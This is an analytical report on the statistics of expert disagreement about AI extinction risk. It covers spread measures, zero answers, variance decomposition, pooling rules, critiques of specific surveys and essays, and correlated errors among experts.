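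The factor of 100 billion is a range, so it depends on the two most extreme people. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* (Grilo, 2024) compares percentiles instead, using 163 answers from all the experts and superforecasters together. Excluding answers of zero, the 5th percentile is about one in a million and the 95th is 37%, which is about 390,000 times as large. Ignoring the top and bottom 5% of answers therefore removes most of the 100-billion-fold gap, but a very large disagreement remains.

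Grilo reports these estimates as annual risks, for which the ratio is 489,000. The two ratios differ because adding up annual risks overstates the total when the risks are large. A risk of 0.593% a year for 78 years gives a total risk of 37%, while the annual risks sum to 46%, because humanity can go extinct only once. For very small risks, the sum and the total are practically the same. A ratio of probabilities can therefore change with the unit of time, even when the opinions are identical.

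The spread on titotal's logarithmic scale was larger for extinction by 2030 than by 2100, most clearly on the AI question, where the AI experts' estimates for 2030 ran from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. In percentage points, the spread can be larger for 2100, as the gap between the two groups' medians shows. For 2030, the AI experts' median was 0.02% and the superforecasters' was 0.0001%, which is 200 times lower but a difference of only about 0.02 percentage points. For 2100, the experts' median was only eight times the superforecasters', but the difference was 2.6 points.

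Disagreement about timing may explain some of this. Two experts might agree that advanced AI, once it exists, would carry a 5% risk of extinction. If one gives a 10% chance that it arrives by 2030 and the other gives 1 in 10,000, their estimates of extinction by 2030 are 0.5% and 0.0005%, a thousandfold difference. If they give 90% and 60% chances that it arrives by 2100, their estimates for that date are 4.5% and 3%. On a logarithmic scale, their estimates are close for 2100 and far apart for 2030, even though they agree on how dangerous the technology is.

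Part of the difference between the dates may also come from using the logarithm of p instead of log-odds. Apart from two outliers, the AI experts' answers for 2100 ran from about 1 in 1,000 to near certainty. Probabilities of 50% and 99% are 0.3 units apart on the base-ten logarithm of p but 2 units apart in base-ten log-odds, because the odds are 1 to 1 and 99 to 1. The logarithm of p therefore understates the disagreement among experts who think extinction by 2100 is likely. For the superforecasters, most of whom gave less than 1%, the choice makes little difference.

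### Zeros, round numbers and small groups

Seven of the 163 answers on extinction from AI by 2100 were exactly zero, and six of those came from superforecasters. Grilo excluded the zeros as nonsensical, because nobody can be infinitely confident that humanity will survive, but supposed that these forecasters had meant an astronomically low number.

How an analyst handles answers of 0% can determine the spread in log-odds. Suppose nine members of a panel say 1% and the tenth says 0%. The standard deviation of log-odds is zero if the analyst drops the tenth answer, 2.8 if the analyst replaces it with one in a million, and 9.0 with one in a quadrillion, the value titotal used to show zeros on a chart. When calculating standard deviations, titotal dropped the zeros and warned that the results might be too low.

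Dropping zeros can also reverse a comparison between two questions. In Grilo's analysis, the ratio of the 95th to the 5th percentile of annual risk is 489,000 for extinction from AI and 5,760 for extinction from nuclear war, so opinions about nuclear war seem much closer together. But ten of the 161 answers about nuclear war were zero. If the analyst keeps them, the 5th percentile for nuclear war is zero and the ratio is infinite. The ratio for AI also rises but stays finite, because fewer than 5% of the answers about AI were zero.

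The smallest non-zero estimates also need caution. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) argues that estimates of very small risks must allow for mistakes in the theory, model and calculation behind them. Suppose a forecaster has an argument that puts the risk at 1 in 100 billion. If the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 1% if it were, the overall estimate should be about 1 in 100,000, a million times higher than the argument alone implies. Some of the enormous spread among the lowest estimates may therefore come from whether forecasters allowed for errors in their reasoning, rather than from disagreement about AI.

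Rounding to 1%, 5% or 10% also affects the spread. Two experts who believe 0.6% and 1.4% may both write 1%, which hides a more than twofold difference in their odds. Two who believe 7% and 8% may write 5% and 10%, which turns a gap of one point into a gap of five. Someone who believes 0.4% and rounds to the nearest whole number reports 0%, which adds another zero to the estimates.

A cluster at 5% can also come from people who know very little. titotal imagines asking a friend for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano has a major eruption in the next 50 years. The friend knows nothing about volcanoes, thinks 1% would sound overconfident, and says 5%. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. If many respondents reason like this, their answers will be close together and hundreds of times too high.

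The answer format can have an even larger effect. In a survey of 912 college graduates that titotal describes, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2% when people answered in percentages. In a follow-up, respondents from the same sample first saw examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 30 million. The two medians differ by about two percentage points, or by a factor of 600,000, which is more than the ratio between the 95th and 5th percentiles among the tournament's forecasters. At least one format must have produced answers far from the truth, and it isn't clear which. Log-odds from two surveys are therefore comparable only if both used the same answer format.

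Some questionnaires make small probabilities awkward to enter. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the Delphi study, respondents divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. An expert who thought a catastrophe had a one-in-a-million chance would have had to give it 0.0001 points and adjust the other four answers to match. Most people in that position would probably enter 0 or 1 instead.

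In small groups, the measured spread depends heavily on who takes part. titotal found that the tournament's 15 specialists in general existential risk were the group most united about AI by 2100, with answers that differed by only one or two orders of magnitude, though they were still deeply divided about the very short term. If 5% of such specialists held an extreme opinion, a random group of 15 would have a 46% chance of including none of them, compared with about 1% for a group of 88. The lack of outliers among the 15 is therefore weak evidence that specialists of this kind agree more than superforecasters do.

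Even without outliers, 15 answers give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If the log-odds follow a bell curve, the standard deviation among all such specialists could plausibly be anywhere from 27% lower to 58% higher than the group's. A 20% fall in spread between two groups of this size would therefore give little reason to think that opinion in the field had narrowed.

### One cluster or two camps

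Two panels can have the same mean and standard deviation and still disagree in different ways. Suppose six experts on panel C say 25% and the other four say 5%, 15%, 35% and 45%. On panel D, five experts say 15% and five say 35%. Both panels have a mean of 25% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

Most of panel C estimates 25%, with a few members higher or lower. Panel D is split into two camps, each with a single shared estimate, and nobody holds the 25% average that falls between them. The other measures don't settle which panel is more divided, since the range is wider for panel C (40 points against 20) but the interquartile range is wider for panel D (20 points against zero).

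A chart of the individual answers would show the difference. The AI safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 had a standard deviation of 24.2 points, which could fit either pattern. Their answers were most common between 20% and 29%, with a second, smaller cluster at 50% and above. A reader who knew only the mean of 34.1% might think that most of the leaders gave estimates close to it.

An analyst who knows which camp each person belongs to can split the total variance into the average variance within the camps and the variance of the camps' means. On panel D, the first part is zero and the second is 10², so all the disagreement is between the camps. The split is useful because evidence on one disputed assumption might bring two such camps together, while disagreement within the camps must have other causes.

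In the tournament, answers among the AI experts and among the superforecasters differed by much more than the two groups' medians did, so the groups were not distinct camps of this kind. An analyst who knew only that someone was a superforecaster would have very little idea what number that person had given.

### The confidence interval of the mean

Many surveys report a confidence interval for the mean, which readers can easily mistake for the spread of the answers. The interval shows how much the mean might have differed if the survey had reached other people of the same kind. Its width depends on the standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of respondents. The interval therefore shrinks as more people answer, even if they disagree as much as before.

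In the Delphi study, the experts' mean probability that dangerous AI capabilities would cause catastrophic harm by 2030, if organisations took no new measures against AI risks, was 21.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. The team calculated the interval by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples from the actual answers, with repeats allowed, and recording how much the mean varies between them. The interval therefore measures uncertainty about the mean, and the experts' individual answers could be spread much more widely than 17% to 26%.

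The study lists 120 experts in this area. If all of them answered, an interval of this width implies a standard error of about 2.4 points and a standard deviation of about 27 points. That is too large for 95% of the answers to have been inside the interval, because even if the rest had all been 100%, the standard deviation would have been only about 18 points. The study also notes that its experts "diverge sharply" on how much probability to give to catastrophic outcomes.

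If the team had surveyed 1,200 people with the same mix of opinions, the average would have been more precise, with an interval of about 20% to 23%. The standard deviation would still have been about 27 points, because the experts would have disagreed just as much.

Panels that disagree by different amounts can also produce intervals of similar width. For false information, another of the study's 24 risks, the interval ran from 8.9% to 18.1%, nearly the same width as the one for dangerous capabilities. But the study lists only 71 experts in that area, and the implied standard deviation is about 20 points, compared with 27 for dangerous capabilities. The experts on dangerous capabilities disagreed more, but their larger number narrowed the interval.

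### Choosing a measure

For decisions about expected losses, the right measure of spread is the difference in percentage points. An expected loss is the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do, so each percentage point adds the same expected loss anywhere on the scale. With eight billion people alive, one percentage point of extinction risk corresponds to 80 million expected deaths. The highest and lowest estimates differ by 240 million expected deaths in panel A and by 1.6 billion in panel B. Two forecasters who put the risk at 1 in a million and 1 in 100 billion differ by only about 8,000 expected deaths, although their odds differ by a factor of 100,000. A government deciding how much to spend on safety can largely ignore the disagreement between those two forecasters, but should care a lot about the one in panel B.

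Log-odds are better for comparing people's views on small risks, because they measure how much evidence separates those views. A piece of evidence shifts the log-odds of everyone who interprets it the same way by the same amount. To reach the highest estimate in panel A, the member with the lowest would need evidence about 4.1 times as probable if the catastrophe is coming as it would be otherwise. In panel B, the figure is only 2.7. By this measure, panel A's members are further apart, even though their estimates all look small.

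For either purpose, survey teams should publish every answer, or at least a chart of them, along with several percentiles. They should report the share of zeros separately and not replace the zeros with an invented small number. For example, on the tournament's question about extinction from AI by 2100, 4% of the 163 answers were exactly zero. Among the rest, the 5th percentile was about one in a million, the median about 1% and the 95th percentile 37%.

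## Is disagreement among experts a measure of uncertainty?

Disagreement is only one part of experts' uncertainty, since a panel can agree completely while all its members remain unsure what will happen. Suppose every member of one panel puts the probability of a catastrophe at 10%, while on another panel half the members say 1% and half say 19%. An outsider who trusts all the members equally would put the risk at 10% after consulting either panel, and so would be equally unsure whether the catastrophe will happen.

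The law of total variance separates this uncertainty into two parts. Suppose we pick a panel member at random, and the catastrophe then happens with the probability p that this member gave. The result is 1 if the catastrophe happens and 0 if it doesn't. For a member who says p, the result has mean p, and its square also has mean p, because 1² = 1 and 0² = 0. Subtracting the square of the mean gives a variance of p − p², or p(1−p).

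The average of p(1−p) over the panel is m minus the average of p², where m is the mean estimate. The variance of the estimates themselves is the average of p² minus m². Adding the two cancels the average of p² and leaves m − m²:

m(1−m) = average of p(1−p) + variance of p

The left side is the outsider's total uncertainty. The right side is the sum of the average within-expert uncertainty and the disagreement between experts. The total is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for both panels. On the split panel, p(1−p) is 0.0099 for the members at 1% and 0.1539 for those at 19%, which averages 0.0819, and the other 0.0081 comes from disagreement. On the united panel, all of the 0.09 is within-expert uncertainty.

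The total depends only on the mean, so narrowing the spread of estimates can't reduce it unless the mean also changes. If the members of the split panel all settled on 10%, the total would still be 0.09. The uncertainty that had shown up as disagreement would now be inside each expert's own estimate.

In the extinction surveys that report both a mean and a standard deviation, disagreement accounts for less than half of the total variance. The 2023 AI Impacts survey had a mean of 16.2% and a standard deviation of 23.0 points, so the total variance is 0.136 and disagreement accounts for 39% of it. Among the AI safety leaders surveyed in February 2026, disagreement accounts for only 26%. Their standard deviation was slightly larger, but their mean was much closer to 50%, which raises the total variance.

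When experts forecast a number rather than the probability of a yes/no event, agreement can reduce total uncertainty. Suppose two economists forecast inflation of 2% and 4%, each with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The variance within each forecast is 1, the variance between them is 1, and the total is 2. If both economists move to 3% and stay as unsure as before, the total falls to 1. The total can fall because an economist can change her central forecast without changing how unsure she is, whereas the probability p that an expert gives a yes/no event determines both.

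### Tests on economic forecasts

Economists often use disagreement among forecasters as a stand-in for uncertainty. Zarnowitz and Lambros (1987), in *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction*, checked this practice using an American survey whose respondents gave both single forecasts and full probability distributions for inflation and the growth of national output. The standard deviation of the single forecasts was usually smaller than the average standard deviation of the respondents' own distributions, so disagreement understated uncertainty. In the data for 1969 to 1981, the understatement was clearest at short horizons. The two measures did tend to move in the same direction.

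Lahiri and Sheng (2010), in *Measuring forecast uncertainty by disagreement*, explain why disagreement understates uncertainty. They split each forecaster's error into an individual part, such as a misreading of last month's figures, and a common part from future shocks that affect everyone, such as a sudden rise in the oil price. Only the individual part makes forecasts differ. Uncertainty therefore equals disagreement plus the variability that forecasters expect from common shocks. For example, if disagreement has a variance of 0.25 and common shocks add 0.75, the forecasts have a standard deviation of half a point, but the total uncertainty has a standard deviation of one point.

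According to this formula, disagreement should be a good guide to uncertainty when the economy is stable and the horizon is short, because common shocks then have little effect. Lahiri and Sheng found support for this in the distributions that professional forecasters reported. The earlier finding about short horizons seems to contradict the formula, possibly because respondents in the older survey didn't narrow their distributions enough as the date they were forecasting approached.

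Lahiri and Sheng favour estimating uncertainty in advance with models that track the economy's recent volatility. Nobody has a comparable data series for AI catastrophes. The uncertainty that experts share is probably large, because a forecast of extinction by 2100 leaves more than seventy years for wars, laws and inventions that none of them foresees.

Experts on the same panel can also differ in how unsure they are. Rich and Tracy (2017), in *The Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement and Their Roles in Economic Prediction*, measured each respondent's uncertainty in the European Central Bank's survey of forecasters and found large differences. A panel's average can therefore combine answers from very confident and very hesitant people.

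Disagreement fails most clearly as a measure of uncertainty when the forecasters are copies of one another. *Prompting for Policy* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers gave a language model a variety of personas and asked each to forecast economic figures. The gap between the upper and lower quantiles of the personas' forecasts was mostly below 0.001 percentage points, about a hundredth of the gap among human forecasters. Yet the two panels often made errors of similar size. For growth two years ahead, the humans missed by 0.90 points on average and the personas by 0.60, which was still hundreds of times their typical spread.

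### How LEAP split its experts' uncertainty

In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) applied the law of total variance to LEAP's forecasts about AI. Across the questions that let experts express a range, each expert's own uncertainty made up 49% of the total variance and disagreement between experts made up 51%.

On these questions, each expert gave three numbers instead of one. For the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, they gave the values they thought the true share had a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. The median answers were 9%, 18% and 28%. The team then fitted a smooth curve to each expert's three numbers, using a beta distribution for quantities with both a lower and an upper limit and a gamma distribution for those with only one. Finally, they combined the curves into a mixture, which amounts to picking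 an expert at random and drawing an outcome from that expert's curve, and split the mixture's variance.

For work hours in 2030, the mixture had a standard deviation of 22 points, and disagreement among the experts accounted for 47% of the variance. If all the experts had adopted the same average forecast but kept their own uncertainty, the standard deviation would have fallen only to about 16 points, a drop of just over a quarter.

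Analysts can't use a fixed ratio to convert disagreement into total uncertainty, because disagreement's share of the total varies by question and horizon. In forecasts of work hours, that share rose from 35% for 2025 to 47% for 2030. In forecasts of the percentage of new drug sales from drugs discovered with AI, it fell from 59% for 2027 to 52% for 2040.

The public's answers suggest that people may also misjudge how uncertain they should be. Within-person uncertainty made up only 37% of the variance among members of the public. When they forecast the share of US ride-hailing trips provided by self-driving cars in 2030, their median lower and upper quartiles were 5% and 20%, compared with 8% and 35% for the experts. Members of the public probably don't know more about self-driving cars than the experts do, so their narrower ranges look like overconfidence. Murphy and colleagues plan to compare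 the two groups' calibration as the answers become known.

The even split also depends on the shape of each expert's curve beyond the outer two of the three numbers, which the team had to extrapolate. Half of the expert's probability lies there, and the variance is very sensitive to how it is spread. The 49% and 51% cover only numerical questions, so they don't apply to the panel's estimates of the probability of a catastrophe. An analyst can split the variance for those with the formula for yes/no events, but that formula doesn't measure how firmly an expert holds her estimate.

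### Three ways to pool a skewed panel

The median, the mean and the geometric mean of odds can give very different results for the same panel. The invented experts from the start of the report first said 1%, 4%, 10%, 25% and 60%, and later 8%, 9%, 10%, 11% and 12%. An analyst finds the geometric mean of odds by converting each estimate to odds, multiplying the five odds together, taking the fifth root and converting the result back to a probability. This is the same as averaging the log-odds. The table also shows the results if all five experts settle on 20% instead.

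| Pooling rule | First survey | Estimates from 8% to 12% | Everyone at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Mean | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 10.6% | 9.9% | 20% |

When the experts converge near 10%, the mean halves and the other two measures hardly change. When they converge on 20%, the mean stays the same and the other two roughly double. So a reader who learns that "experts now agree" can't tell whether the pooled risk went up or down, even if they know all the original estimates.

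The best argument for the median is that a careless or exaggerated answer has little effect on it. That same resistance is a weakness if the expert at 60% has seen something the others haven't, because the median doesn't reflect how alarming she thinks it is.

The mean is the right probability for someone who thinks each expert is equally likely to have the right estimate. It also keeps probabilities consistent across several outcomes. Murphy and colleagues used means for their slow, moderate and rapid progress scenarios because each expert's three probabilities sum to 100%, so the three means do too, while the medians may not.

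But the mean can be badly calibrated even if every expert is well calibrated, a result that Murphy and colleagues cite from Ranjan and Gneiting. Suppose it rains on half of all days. One forecaster always says 50%. Another, with better information, says 90% on half the days and 10% on the rest, and is right about those frequencies. Both are well calibrated. On the days when the better forecaster says 90%, the mean of the two forecasts is 70%, but it rains 90% of the time.

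An advantage of the geometric mean of odds is that it gives the same result whether the analyst pools before or after the experts update on new evidence. Suppose the five experts in the first survey all learn of an experiment whose result is twice as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Each expert's odds double, so the geometric mean doubles too. The order does affect the mean of the probabilities. An analyst who pools first and then doubles the odds gets 33%, while one who lets the experts update first gets 29%.

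The geometric mean's weakness is that tiny estimates can pull it down sharply. If the expert at 1% had said one in a million, the arithmetic mean would have dropped only from 20% to 19.8%, but the geometric mean of odds would have dropped from 10.6% to 1.8%. A single answer of zero, like those in the 2022 forecasting tournament, would have made the geometric mean zero.

If experts' estimates move closer together in log-odds, their mean can fall even though the experts are no less worried overall. If each of the five moves halfway towards the group's average log-odds, the mean falls from 20% to 13%, because the high estimates lose more percentage points than the low ones gain. The geometric mean stays at 10.6%.

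### From survey spread to a risk below 3%

*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-making organisation, treats the spread of survey answers as uncertainty about the true risk and concludes that the risk is more likely than not below 3%. This conclusion depends on the choice between a mean and a geometric mean.

Its author surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. The questions followed a model by Joseph Carlsmith that breaks the path to catastrophe into steps, all of which must happen. The survey assumed that someone invents artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. An "aligned" system reliably pursues the aims its developers intend.

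| Step, assuming all the earlier ones | Average answer |
|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| The AI meets inputs that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% |
| It goes on to disempower roughly all of humanity | 57.0% |
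| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |

Multiplying the six averages gives a risk of 18.7%. The essay then uses a different method, taken from a paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why humanity has seen no sign of aliens. A computer picks one respondent's answer to each question at random and multiplies the six answers together. It repeats this 5,000 times, and the essay treats each product as the level of risk in one possible world.

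About half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or more. The geometric mean was 1.6%. Low risks are so common because one low answer is enough to produce them, and even an answer of 100% can't raise the product. For example, four answers of 60%, one of 10% and one of 100% multiply to about 1.3%.

The arithmetic in this argument is correct, but it doesn't lower the average risk. When the computer picks the six answers independently, the mean of the products equals the product of the means, apart from random variation, so it is still 18.7%. The figure falls to 1.6% only because the argument summarizes the same products by their geometric mean.

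For many decisions, the mean is the right figure to use. If a thousand planets had risks distributed like the 5,000 products, about 187 would suffer a catastrophe, not the 16 that a 1.6% risk on each planet would imply. Someone deciding how much to spend on protection before learning which planet she lives on should therefore use the mean, 18.7%, even though most planets are safer than that. The essay concedes that readers could dispute whether 1.6% gives fair betting odds, and it emphasizes the distribution more than any single figure.

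The essay also assumes that the six answers are independent, which its author calls a serious weakness. Suppose a survey has only two respondents, a worried one who gives 90% for every step and a sceptic who gives 40%. Multiplying each respondent's own six answers gives 53% and 0.4%, with a mean of 27%. If the simulation instead draws each answer at random from either respondent, the mean falls to 7.5%, because most of the simulated worlds mix the two sets of answers in ways that neither respondent believes. The share of worlds below 3% also falls, from a half to about a third. Only the geometric mean, 4.7%, is the same either way.

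The essay's 1.6% would therefore stay the same if the author kept each person's answers together, but the 18.7% and the share of worlds below 3% might change. When the survey asked people directly for the overall risk, the average was 23.2%, higher than the 18.7% from mixing different people's answers. This hints that worried respondents gave high answers to several questions at once, but people's overall estimates may simply not match the product of their own estimates for each step.

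The assumption that each respondent's answer describes a possible world is harder to defend. Suppose a respondent thinks that humans will either certainly contain a misaligned AI or certainly fail to, but she can't tell which, so she answers 50%. The simulation includes worlds in which containment has a 50% chance of success, although she believes no such world exists. Some respondents told the author they had complicated beliefs of this kind, but the survey had no way to record them.

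Treating respondents as possible worlds also makes the result depend on who replies. If twenty more sceptics had taken part, the simulation would have produced more low-risk worlds, even if they had no new information. The author acknowledges that the headline figure really describes what people interested in AI believe.

If all 42 respondents had given the average answer to each question, every simulated world would have had a risk of 18.7%, so none would have been below 3%. The geometric mean would have been almost twelve times as high as with their actual answers. Under this method, if respondents had merely copied one another, we would conclude that the world is dangerous instead of probably safe.

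The conclusion that the risk is probably below 3% also depends on which answers go into the simulation. When the author used only the answers from self-described experts, or adjusted figures from Carlsmith and his reviewers, the risk was below 3% in between 35% and 40% of the simulated worlds, so a risk above 3% was more likely than not.

The model includes only one route to catastrophe and only one AGI. If there were twenty AGIs, each with an independent 1.6% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 28%.

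The essay is more persuasive when it recommends studying the steps people disagree about most. The average estimate that a misaligned AI could disempower humanity was 57% among all respondents and 76% among the experts, a much larger gap than on any other step. Evidence about containment could therefore change the overall estimates considerably, while more discussion of whether companies have incentives to build AGI would hardly affect them.

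### Ranges, evidence and decisions

Narayanan and Kapoor think that policymakers shouldn't rely on estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and an astronomer can estimate the risk of an asteroid strike from physics. In their view, forecasters of this risk have nothing comparable, so a percentage only makes a personal judgment look precise. If they are right, a panel that agrees on 10% is no more useful to a government than one that ranges from 1% to 60%.

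*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes asking for more than a probability. Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so the evidence for rolling a star amounts to 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. The three hidden sides could also have stars, which would make four in total, so the Plausibility of rolling a star is 4/6. If you assume that the hidden sides resemble the ones you have seen, the probability is 1/3.

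An expert on AI risk could describe her view in the same way, with three numbers that sum to one: her certainty that a catastrophe will happen, her certainty that it won't, and her ignorance. Her probability of catastrophe is the first number divided by the sum of the first two. An expert with 0.25, 0.75 and 0 gives a probability of 25% and claims to know everything relevant. An expert with 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996 also gives 25% but admits to knowing almost nothing. Both would give the same answer in an ordinary survey, and the formula p(1−p) gives the same value for both.

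The three numbers can also show that experts disagree about less than it seems. Lohn gives a hypothetical example of a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% and a worried expert who puts it at 25%, but who both have a certainty of 0.0005 that catastrophe will happen. They differ only in how much evidence they see against it and how much they think they don't know. But Lohn infers from what real sceptics and worried experts have said that they also disagree about the evidence for catastrophe.

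These numbers have their own problems, especially when an analyst combines experts' estimates. Lohn gives the example of two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If they are ignorant about the remaining probability, their combined Belief is 32% and their Plausibility is 100%. If they instead assign the rest to "no catastrophe", the result depends on the method. Dempster's rule gives 4.2% for both Belief and Plausibility. Yager's rule, which counts conflict between experts as ignorance, gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Lohn admits that this variety of results is an important shortcoming.

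Dempster's rule gives 4.2%, which is below both experts' estimates, because it starts from even odds and treats each estimate as independent evidence against catastrophe. If the starting probability were 1%, the same estimates would be independent evidence for catastrophe, and Bayes' rule would combine them into 81%. The starting probability affects the result far more than the difference between 15% and 20% does.

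Most of what Yager's rule counts as conflict also comes from each expert's own uncertainty about the outcome, rather than from disagreement between them. In Lohn's example the conflict is 29%, but it would still be 28.9% if both experts had said 17.5%.

Lohn suggests that high ignorance may make Plausibility alarmingly high and so encourage stronger policies. But someone with no evidence either way would have to give any catastrophe, even an imaginary one, a Plausibility of 100%. A government that acted on Plausibility alone couldn't decide which dangers to address first.

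Decisions still require giving weights to the estimates, even if nobody states them. Suppose a safety measure would halve the risk of a catastrophe and costs 1% as much as the catastrophe would. It is worth buying if the risk is above 2%, so a government that accepts only that the risk is between 3% and 30% can buy it without choosing a number. If the price rises to 5% of the damage, the measure is worth buying only if the risk is above 10%, and the range is no longer enough to decide. The government then has to act as if the risk were above 10%, by buying the measure, or below 10%, by refusing it. Considering only the worst case is also a choice of weights, because it gives all the weight to 30%.

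A range is therefore most useful when the same decision is right at both ends. *'Dissolving' AI Risk* argues that this is usually the case now, because cheap ways to reduce the risk would be worthwhile whether it is 1% or 10%. Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence for the catastrophe is and how strong the evidence against it is.

The united and split panels show why the extra questions matter. Suppose a measure costs $5 billion and would prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise do $100 billion of damage. Both panels have a mean of 10%, so the measure would prevent an expected $10 billion of damage, and the government should buy it in either case. With the split panel, it might first fund research to find out whether 1% or 19% is right. If the answer is 1%, the government can skip the measure, saving $5 billion and accepting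 an expected loss of $1 billion, for a net gain of $4 billion. There is an even chance of that result, so the research is worth up to $2 billion.

The research could be worth the same $2 billion with the united panel, even though there seems to be nothing for it to settle. Each member may have said 10% because she thinks the research is equally likely to move her estimate to 1% or to 19%. The government could discover this only by asking the experts how much they expect their estimates to change.

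## How can a panel agree closely and be wrong together?

A panel can agree closely and still be wrong if its members all make the same mistake. A shared mistake doesn't change the gaps between their answers, and averaging can't remove it. A simple model of experts' errors shows how a panel can become less accurate while its estimates draw closer together.

The model uses log-odds. The target is the probability that the best use of the available evidence would support, and each expert misses it for two reasons:

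estimate = target + shared error + individual error

Everyone on the panel shares an error, perhaps because they all rely on one mistaken assumption. Each expert also has an individual error. The individual errors are independent of one another and of the shared error, and they average out to zero over many experts.

Suppose the target is 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. One expert's individual error multiplies the odds by 1.5 and another's divides them by 1.5, so without any shared error they would estimate 7.3% and 3.4%. If a shared error then multiplies everyone's odds by four, they estimate 24% and 12%. In both cases, the first expert's odds are 2.25 times the second's. Subtracting one expert's log-odds from the other's cancels the target and the shared error, leaving only the difference between their individual errors.

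The spread therefore carries no information about the shared error unless some other fact connects the two, such as how far a single expert's estimate usually is from the truth. If the experts differed from one another by much less than that distance, the rest of their error would have to be shared.

### The same narrowing with different errors

Let v be the variance of one expert's error, r the correlation between any two experts' errors, and n the number of experts. Two experts have only the shared error in common, so its variance is rv, and each individual error has the remaining variance, (1−r)v. Estimates differ only because of individual errors, so the expected variance among them, which is the measure of spread here, is

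v(1−r)

The average of the estimates contains the whole shared error plus the average of n individual errors, which has a variance of (1−r)v/n. The expected squared error of the average is therefore

v[r + (1−r)/n]

The table starts with 100 experts and shows three changes that each cut the spread from 0.9 to 0.4.

| Panel of 100 experts | v | r | Spread | Squared error of the average | Effective number of opinions |
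|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.109 | 9.2 |
| Errors become more alike | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.604 | 1.7 |
| All errors shrink in proportion | 0.44 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.048 | 9.2 |
| Only individual errors shrink | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.104 | 4.8 |

When experts' errors become more alike, each expert is as inaccurate as before, but the panel's average is much less accurate because fewer errors cancel out. If the target is 10%, the starting panel's average is typically near 7% or 13%. Once the errors are more alike, the average is typically near 5% or 20%, even though the experts' estimates are closer together.

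When v falls and r stays the same, a narrower spread does mean greater accuracy. Good experiments could do this if they corrected both a misunderstanding all the experts shared and the mistakes each made alone. The spread falls to 0.4 again, but this time the squared error of the average falls by more than half.

If experts correct only their individual errors, each becomes more accurate but the average hardly improves, because averaging had already removed most of those errors. If every member of the starting panel instead moved a third of the way towards the panel's average, the spread would also fall to 0.4, but the average and its error would not change.

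The usual standard error of the mean can make the problem harder to notice, because its formula assumes independent answers. When r, the correlation between experts' errors, rises from 0.1 to 0.6, the standard error falls from 0.095 to 0.063 and the confidence interval narrows, even though the typical error of the average rises from 0.33 to 0.78.

The spread measures how much averaging helps. A single expert's expected squared error is v, and the average's is lower by almost exactly the spread (0.89 for the starting panel and 0.40 once the errors are more alike). *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) describes correlation as a constant loss in accuracy that doesn't shrink as experts are added, and finds that averaging is most useful when correlation is low. When the spread is small, the average is not much better than a typical member's answer, but that answer may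 be excellent or terrible.

### How many opinions a panel is worth

The average of m independent experts has an expected squared error of v/m. Setting this equal to the error of the real panel and solving for m gives the effective number of opinions:

n/(1+(n−1)r)

Suppose all experts are equally accurate individually. If the errors of 100 experts have a correlation of 0.1, their average is about as accurate as that of 9 independent experts. If the correlation is 0.6, their average is less accurate than that of two independent experts.

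The formula comes from Clemen and Winkler's *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985). They analysed sources whose errors follow a joint bell curve and showed that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. They called the upper limits on that number "remarkably low". As the number of experts, n, grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, so no panel can be worth more than 10 independent experts if the correlation between their errors, r, is 0.1. At that correlation, the 1,321 researchers who answered the main extinction question in the 2023 AI Impacts survey would count as 9.9 independent experts, and a survey ten times as large would have added less than 0.1 to that number.

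The same number appears when someone combines experts' evidence instead of averaging their estimates. For n experts whose evidence has correlation ρ, *Tell Me Why* (2025) adds up the evidence in log-odds and multiplies the total by 1/(1+(n−1)ρ). If each of five experts has private evidence that would double your odds on its own, and the evidence is independent, hearing all five multiplies your odds by 32. With a correlation of 0.5, the five count as 1.67 experts and your odds rise only about 3.2 times. With a correlation of 1, your odds only double, because all five experts have told you the same thing. *Tell Me Why* finds that experts' written reasons are valuable between these extremes, because they help the listener separate overlapping evidence from new evidence. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) reaches the same limit of 1/ρ for a large group.

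An extra expert who resembles the rest usually adds very little, as Morrison and Schmittlein also conclude in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991). One who makes different mistakes can add a lot. Adding 900 similar experts to the panel of 100 with a correlation of 0.6 would reduce the squared error of the average only from 0.604 to 0.600. Adding a single outsider of ordinary accuracy, whose errors are unrelated to the panel's, could reduce it to 0.38. But the analyst would have to give the outsider 38% of the total weight, rather than the 1% they would get in a simple average of 101 people.

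### Condorcet's jury theorem

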